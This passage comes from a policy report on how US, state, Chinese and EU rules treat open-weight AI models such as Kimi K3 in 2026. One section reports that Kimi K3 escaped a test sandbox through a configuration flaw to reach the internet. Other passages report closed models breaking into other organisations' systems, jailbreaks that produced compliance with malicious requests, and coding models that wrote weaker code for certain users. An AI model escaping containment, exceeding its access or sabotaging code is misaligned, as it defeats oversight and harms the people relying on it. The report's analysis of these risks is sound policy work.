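| Epoch AI | Open-weight models with closed ones, early 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading US models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | Chinese open-weight models with the best closed ones, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |

The Epoch AI and CAISI figures predate Kimi K3, and commentators disagreed about how much the model had changed them. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged that the gap had shrunk from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi was less impressed, because a preliminary, unofficial Epoch score put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggested it was about as good as anyone should have expected from a Chinese model in July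 2026.

The cyber estimate matters most for the federal review, which officials were considering extending to open models at the level of GPT-5.6, released on July 9. If Chinese open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one will reach that level between November 2026 and February 2027.

Moonshot may have delayed that moment slightly. It launched an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23 and said it had cut hacking data from the training material before publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). By the company's own figures, the finished model solves 81% of the problems on one difficult cyber benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Most of the ability remains, but a Chinese developer took this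 precaution without an American scheme requiring it.

In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a measure of general ability, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

### How many people use Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by the Manhattan Institute. Developers had also published 151,448 modified versions of Qwen on the site, 2.6 times as many as of all Meta's models combined. But download counts don't measure use, since a downloaded model may be used for years or not at all.

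OpenRouter's records measure use more directly. Chinese open-weight models handled 1.2% of the text on OpenRouter in late 2024 and nearly 30% at their peaks in 2025. By April 2026, Chinese developers' share was above 45%. In mid-July, models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and all five were open-weight.

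On August 25, open-weight models from all countries accounted for 54% of use on a similar service run by the software company Vercel, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The share had been 62% three days earlier, so a single day's figure is weak evidence of typical use.

None of these figures covers the whole market. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in OpenRouter's records, which makes American closed models look less popular than they are. Privately run copies of models are missing too. But the figures show that Chinese models are a normal choice for developers who compare several suppliers.

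### The escape from a test environment

On August 7, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The American research organization Frontier Security ran the test with free software from the UK AI Security Institute. The OECD incident record *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) adds that the model used a configuration flaw to reach the internet and did no direct harm. The OECD's AI-generated summary places the test in the UK, but Insurance Journal makes clear that the institute supplied only the software.

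Frontier's researchers concluded that Kimi K3 lacks cyber controls. The test supports a narrower conclusion, that the model will use an opening left in its sandbox. It doesn't show that the model could defeat a properly configured sandbox. OpenAI's and Meta's closed models had already gone further by entering other organisations' systems.

But anyone who runs Kimi K3 as an agent on a private server has to build the sandbox themselves, and many will do it less carefully than a security company would.

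### What Washington can do without a developer's consent

The US government can test a Chinese model as soon as the public can use it. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it was still only a hosted service, which limited the tests they could run. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability therefore rests on one benchmark. After Moonshot published the weights, Irregular ran the model on machines it chose and gave it three sets of cyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the model as particularly effective at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack.

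Such tests tell defenders what to expect, but they come too late to give them a head start.

Officials can also warn users. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory discouraging the use of Chinese models, according to Axios, and they would have had evidence to cite. In a 2025 test summarised by the Manhattan Institute, CAISI used common jailbreaks on DeepSeek's most secure model, which then complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Attackers were also 12 times more likely, on average, to hijack an agent built on DeepSeek. In June 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor.

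Hijacked agents and faulty code harm the company that runs the model, so that company has good reason to heed an advisory. But an advisory does not stop an attacker who chose Kimi K3 because it rarely refuses.

The government can also decide what its own agencies buy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) lists procurement bans among the main measures Washington was using by October. Such a ban protects federal systems and can influence contractors, but it doesn't reach the start-ups that make up much of the market for Chinese models.

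Restrictions on hosting would affect far more users, though probably not a determined attacker. The government could set security conditions for hosts, as officials considered doing in 2025. It could also put a developer on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. According to Axios, a listing would effectively bar Americans from accessing the developer's models without a licence. A government panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

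### Distillation and the restrictions that followed

Accusations of copying drove the 2026 push for restrictions at least as much as safety concerns did. In July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models (training on their outputs) and of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most powerful chips, The Straits Times reported. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

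Some officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in response, and MacCarthy thinks American industry campaigned for open weights mainly to stop them. By late July, the White House favoured bans on specific models over a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, Zhang (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said the plans came from fear of losing technological dominance and would not stop China's progress.

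Whether a model was distilled is a poor test of whether it is dangerous. A ban on distilled models would cover a harmless model that had copied Claude's writing style but not a dangerous one trained independently. Distillation could still matter for safety indirectly, because a developer that can cheaply copy a leading model's abilities will reach any fixed danger threshold sooner.

By mid-October, no ban on a Chinese model had followed, and the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. It restricted access to computing power instead. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires US chip suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's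 more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. (SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) Some operators that already provide such services have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

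The rule may slow the training of future models, but it leaves every copy of Kimi K3 where it is.

### Would testing American models help Chinese ones?

The July letter from Nvidia and its allies warned that early restrictions on open models could "drive innovation overseas", and people have since made the same argument about testing. Federal testers can delay a release from Meta but not one from China's Moonshot. During the delay, developers starting new projects choose a Chinese model, adapt it to their needs and have little reason to switch later.

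The size of the effect depends first on the length of the delay, which the executive order limits to 30 days. Moonshot's major releases have come about six months apart, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. If an American model would otherwise lead the open-weight market for six months, a 30-day delay would shorten that lead by about a sixth.

Developers already wait before publishing weights, from 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to about two months for Meta's Muse Spark. If government testers worked during these periods, they would often delay publication by less than 30 days, and in Meta's case possibly not at all.

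A delay also matters less if users choose mainly by price. The Manhattan Institute believes that Chinese models "win today largely on price", because any company with servers can offer them and competition pushes their price down towards the cost of computing. Axios pointed out that most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model available. A month's wait for one powerful American model changes very little for a business that wants cheap help with routine coding.

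Price doesn't explain every customer's choice, though. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's service, a third less than Kimi K3 but more than the standard prices of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Customers who pay that much presumably choose the model for its capabilities. In July, Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) found no Western open model as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. American developers were losing these customers even though no federal test was delaying their releases, and a better model would have done more to win the customers back than an earlier release.

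The timing of a review matters mainly because it affects how reliably American companies release open-weight models. According to the Manhattan Institute, a chief reason developers use Chinese models is that American companies release open weights as one-off events, so developers can't plan around the next one. A review with a fixed deadline is easy to plan for, but one that officials can extend or change without notice would make this problem worse. The institute proposes giving American companies antitrust protection when they cooperate on security, in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. It doesn't treat testing itself as the obstacle, and its proposal would require each model to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

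A month is also shorter than the delays that Washington is now imposing on Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the new computing rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. One person put the release of its next flagship model, Kimi K4, at around the middle of 2027, according to The Business Times.

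These forecasts come from unnamed people and depend on the rule working as intended. The effect will vary by company. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips.

The competition argument is therefore persuasive against a long or unpredictable compulsory review, but fairly weak against 30 days of testing for the few American models above the threshold. It is even weaker against the current scheme, because a developer that feared the delay could decline the testing.

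### Access to the US market as leverage

Critics also cite concerns about China as a reason to oppose the exemption. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that there is "a huge overlap between the best open-source models and the best Chinese models", so excluding open models leaves out most of the foreign ones that concern officials. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, thought the exemption could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Free Chinese models do not face the month of government tests and requests for changes that their closed American competitors may face.

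Ending the exemption alone would not fix this, because a voluntary review can't compel Moonshot to take part. MacCarthy therefore proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. He argues that the administration's exemption for open models removes an incentive for China to cooperate on reducing AI risks. He cites existing joint work by US and Chinese police against child pornography networks and online scam centres as evidence that narrow cooperation is possible.

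Chinese developers would have American business to lose. Z.ai offers models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Moonshot's licence gives it a chance to charge the larger American hosts. Moonshot has also told investors it plans to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by thezvi, and those investors would want to know about American sales.

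But Washington would have to be willing to carry out the threat. If Moonshot refused to comply, American start-ups would lose a model they like, and security teams such as Hugging Face's could lose the kind of tool they used to investigate the July attack. The administration decided in June not to blacklist DeepSeek, which suggests that it didn't want that confrontation.

The condition would also need a standard that a foreign company could meet. Moonshot can't check its model against a classified threshold, and it is unlikely to send its weights to the NSA. A published test, run by CAISI or an independent laboratory, would be more realistic.

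Beijing has more leverage over these companies than Washington does. On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict a model's core technology if the model was trained on data the government considers important and either has at least 2 trillion parameters, as Kimi K3 does, or ranks among the world's top ten. The Commerce Ministry cited the risk that non-state groups could use such models to attack critical infrastructure, a concern similar to the one behind the American review.

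The draft is lenient toward open models. The Straits Times reported that it would not cover open-source technology already in the public domain and would offer automatic licences for some other open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that companies had to start registering certain exports immediately, before the rules became final. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 19 days later.

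Public consultation on the draft ran until November 15 (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). If the final rules require a real safety assessment before publication, they could do more to delay a dangerous Chinese model than anything in the American framework. China could also use them as a bargaining tool. ChinaTalk describes the export list as a collection of technologies that China can make other countries depend on.

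### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. Before the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This part of the talks is the closest to the federal review. An agreed way of testing would give Chinese developers a standard their own government had accepted.

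The incident channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

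As far as public reporting shows, the two governments had reached no agreement on open-weight models by early December, and Washington had not made safety testing a condition of access to the US market. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

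## Rules that cover open-weight developers in other ways

A government can also place safety duties on the company that makes a model, regardless of how the company releases it. The White House moved in this direction on September 29, 2026, when six companies signed the accord, eight weeks after officials told companies about the exemption.

### The accord of September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea for the accord and circulated the draft, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). He had discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support among the executives at the White House lunch where they agreed to it. The leaders of two companies that publish weights therefore had a large part in the agreement. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff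 Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord is addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The signatories promise four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems
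- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and has faults repaired
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor and ensures that the company fixes any problems

None of the four layers distinguishes open from closed models, so Meta and Nvidia made the same promises about the weights they publish as about those they keep private. In practice, the first layer covers less of an open-weight model's lifecycle, because Meta can't monitor copies that other people run privately.

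The text contains no penalties or timetable. It also names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the companies to work out standards at regular meetings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Several of the practices were not new to the signatories, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

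The meeting on December 3 added dates to the commitments. Besides hiring an auditor by December 31, each company is to form its internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place, CNA (2026) reported. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, also the target date for the first board review. An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed standard to audit against for a month, and a board committee that meets in January may have to judge compliance with rules the company has just written.

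### What an audit can do that a test can't

A pre-release test measures what one model can do, while an audit checks whether a company does what it promised, across all its models and over a longer period.

Suppose a company has promised that, before publishing a model's weights, it will fine-tune the model as an attacker might. A tester would do the fine-tuning and measure the result. An auditor would look for records showing that the company ran the test before publishing the weights, that the staff involved were free to report a bad result, and that managers applied the limit they had announced. The auditor could also find tests that the company ran but never published, which outsiders can't find in its documentation.

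Oktenli objects that a test result goes out of date once users alter the weights. That objection is weak against an audit, because an audit examines the company's conduct. An audit can also cover models that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face.

But a company can pass an audit by keeping weak promises, and the auditor may report too late. If an auditor finds in June that a company skipped its tests in March, a closed-model developer can suspend the model and run the tests, while an open-weight developer can only do better with its next release. An audit of an open-weight developer therefore helps mainly if it happens before the weights are published, or if expecting it makes staff more careful.

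The board committee is better placed to prevent a bad release, since managers answer to the board. The accord calls for the committee to oversee the controls and the repair of faults, but doesn't give it a vote on releases. A company that wanted the accord to work for open weights could add that vote and wait to upload a model until the committee has seen the test results.

### California's SB 53

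California has had a binding law of this kind since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, gives the text of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and has no exemption for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing weights.

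Any developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

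These larger companies must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that companies originally made voluntarily. For example, Meta's framework requires tests before an open release to include extra training of the model. If Meta skipped that training and the act covered the model, California could sue. Meta could loosen the framework first, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

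The act sets no minimum standard for the tests. A company whose framework allowed it to publish a dangerous model could do so lawfully. The company can also release the report at the same time as the weights, which gives defenders no time to prepare.

One clause relevant to the marginal-risk debate lets a developer disregard the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model of the kind that chatbots use). A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not another model such as Kimi K3, to show that a dangerous answer was already available. This blocks the easiest way for small increases in risk to add up over successive releases.

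Other parts of the act were clearly written with closed models in mind. The framework has to explain how the company protects "unreleased model weights". Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An open-weight developer discovers fewer incidents because it can't see private use of its models. The act partly makes up for this by letting the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

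The act mostly doesn't cover companies that adapt other developers' models, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that fine-tunes a published model for medical records therefore has no duties under the act, and neither does someone who cheaply fine-tunes the same model to be better at hacking. Only companies above the revenue threshold can be fined, so a smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report but faces no penalty under the act if it doesn't.

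### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. As in California, the revenue threshold is the same whether or not customers can download a company's models.

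Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They resemble the third layer of the accord, except that a company can't drop them when the politics change.

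A 72-hour reporting deadline is useful when the developer can act within that time. If the fault is in published weights, a quick report mainly helps the state by letting it warn hospitals, utilities and other likely targets.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would apply similar duties nationwide. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill uses California's 10^26 threshold and almost the same definition of deployment, and it also has no exemption for open weights.

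The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a substantial modification and so require a new public report. A company that sold a closed model in August and published its weights in October would have to report twice, with an assessment of catastrophic risk each time. The bill would therefore settle, for its own purposes, what happens when a closed model becomes an open one, which the federal review leaves unresolved.

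Duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous three years:

| Level | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone that has trained a model above 10^26 operations | A public report before or at release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A safety framework and an annual audit of whether the company follows it |
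| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks whether the company follows its framework, while the licensed organisation that does the outside assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer could count the benefits of wide access, but it would also have to count the risk from copies it can't correct.

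Fines reach $1 million a day for each violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

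An order would cover versions of the original model made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted together with them. That might include a hosting company working with the developer, but probably not a stranger who had downloaded the weights a month earlier. Like other restrictions on weights, the power would be most useful before the developer uploads them.

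These orders would become the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could not use export controls for that purpose, and developers would get written reasons, a hearing and access to a court. That should appeal to companies that fear an unpredictable licensing system, including those that publish weights.

A harsher bill from 2025 addressed open release directly. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless they were complying with a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the penalty at no less than $1 million a day.

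The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). But on December 1, Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to override only less strict state laws. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3, 2027, dies with the current Congress, so Trahan would probably have to introduce the new version in the next one.

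### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

Republican Representative Gabe Evans's bill, H.R. 10152, would mainly promote open models. It would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to adopting American open models and help remove them. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for censorship, data security, safeguards against misuse and whether they could help with weapons, and publish a comparison with American models, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026).

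As Evans's office describes it, the bill does not require American developers to test their models. The public comparison covers the cost, capabilities and performance of American models, while the risk assessment covers foreign ones. Extending the risk assessment to American open models would be a small change and would give hospitals and banks the same information about Muse Spark Open as about Kimi K3.

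Evans introduced the bill on August 27, and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as still in committee, so it too will expire in January unless Congress passes it before then.

### The European Union's conditional exemption

The European Union also exempts open models from some rules, but not if a model is dangerous enough. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model. Open-source developers are exempt from both requirements if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

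This relief does not apply if the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

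In Europe, the most capable open-weight models lose their relief. The American exemption works the opposite way, since it matters only for open-weight models above the NSA's classified threshold.

A developer can also lose the relief by using a custom licence. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict users by their size or require some users to obtain a separate commercial licence. Moonshot requires larger hosting companies to sign an agreement before selling Kimi K3, so its licence would probably be excluded.

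The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that suit the way a model will be released and can withstand fine-tuning attacks as well as jailbreaks, which is harder to achieve when the weights are published. Signatories also agree to protect the weights until they publish them and, generally, to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Mistral signed the code and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's requirements another way.

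The act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which the Commission could impose on these developers from August 2, 2026. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, this would remove only the official copies.

### Two proposals for a middle course

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers antitrust protection in return for scheduled open releases that pass a risk evaluation. The leading American developers have already asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against theft, distillation and other security threats.

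The trade would get open-weight models tested without forcing any developer to take part, and it would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a reason to publish models they now keep closed. The institute notes that these companies keep even older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

Its main weakness is that a company may have few models to publish, because each one has to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to release and unlikely to give away the company's trade secrets. The institute accepts this possibility. The number of eligible models could also fall, because as Chinese open-weight models improve at hacking, an American model that beats them becomes more likely to fail the evaluation. The company would then have to miss its scheduled release, which defeats the purpose of the schedule, or press the evaluator to pass the model.

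Oktenli's proposal in the Washington Examiner keeps the exemption and relies on disclosure. Besides the model hashes and the tests of systems in use, Oktenli wants the government to publish the categories of ability that concern it, without revealing its classified tests. Open-weight developers would publish evaluations that others can reproduce, details of their training and fine-tuning, and the conditions under which they tested their safety claims.

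Reproducible evaluations work particularly well for open-weight models. If a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises, anyone can download the model, check the hash to confirm it is the same file, and run the exercises again. The developer of a closed model can change it on its servers, so outsiders can't be certain they are testing the same version. The method works less well for biological weapons, because publishing the test questions could help an attacker.

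The plan's weakness is that Oktenli would only encourage developers to make these disclosures, so a developer with a bad result could leave it out. Even an honest evaluation would come too late if the developer published it alongside the weights. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk helps with dishonest disclosure by the developers it covers, but it doesn't address timing. Asking developers for the evaluation a month before they publish the weights would fix the timing but cause the delay that Oktenli wants to avoid.

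### Comparing the triggers

The schemes differ most in what brings a company or a model within their scope.

| Scheme | Trigger | What it requires, and when | Penalty | What changes if the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review | Cyber capability, for closed models only | Up to 30 days of government access before release to trusted partners | None | The model is left out |
| Accord | The company's signature | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee; first deadlines December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | None | Nothing in the four layers |
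| California SB 53 | Training compute, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A public report by the time of release; a safety framework for larger companies | Up to $1 million per violation, for larger companies | Nothing, since publication counts as deployment |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | A safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | The revenue trigger stays the same |
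| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Set by state law | The size trigger stays the same |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training compute, with more duties as revenue and spending rise | A public report by the time of release; audits and outside assessments for larger companies | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Publishing a closed model's weights can require a new report |
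| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (bill) | Open release and the developer's nationality | Government support for US models and assessments of foreign ones | None described for developers | US models qualify for support |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Some relief, which ends at systemic risk |
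| Manhattan Institute | The company's claim to antitrust protection | Scheduled open releases, each after an independent evaluation | Presumably loss of the protection | Publication is part of the bargain |
| Oktenli | Open release, or high-risk use | Disclosures by developers; tests of systems in use | None | The model stays outside the federal review |

A capability trigger tracks danger most closely, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the rule applies. A revenue trigger is easy to check in a company's accounts and exempts small firms, but revenue indicates little about a particular model, and a small company could publish a dangerous one. A trigger based on open release is the easiest for outsiders to see but the least informative about danger, since it covers a tiny translation model and Kimi K3 alike.

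Legislators have mostly preferred training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training text. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token and trains on 50 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations. That is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

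On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If California's law and the FRONTIER Act count operations the same way, some of the most capable models in the world fall below the 10^26 threshold in their definitions of a frontier model.

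Anthropic would still be covered as a company if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But the main duties in SB 53 (the transparency reports and the safety framework) apply only to models above the threshold. The act's whistleblower protections cover employees who report a catastrophic danger from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the threshold.

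Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. That weakens another argument for compute triggers, which is that outsiders can verify them. An open-weight model's parameter count is public, but the developer may not disclose how much text it used or how much computing went into later training.

Open-weight models are especially likely to fall below such a computing threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and open-weight models usually reach a given ability months after the first closed model. Suppose the first closed model needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations to reach some level of hacking skill, and better methods cut the requirement by a third before an open-weight developer gets there. The open-weight model then needs only 8 × 10^25 operations, so the rule covers only the closed model, even though the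 open-weight one is equally good at hacking and can't be withdrawn.

Regulators would find this hard to correct under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The bill requires the responsible official to set the thresholds so that they include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but allows the official only to raise them. If dangerous models turned out to need only 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and can recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

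Lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10^25 floating-point operations would cover more of the models the rules should cover, along with many harmless ones. That is tolerable if crossing the threshold only requires the developer to run a test and report the result, and heavier duties depend on what the test finds. Open-weight developers would then also have to test altered versions of their models before uploading the weights, while they can still decide whether to release them.
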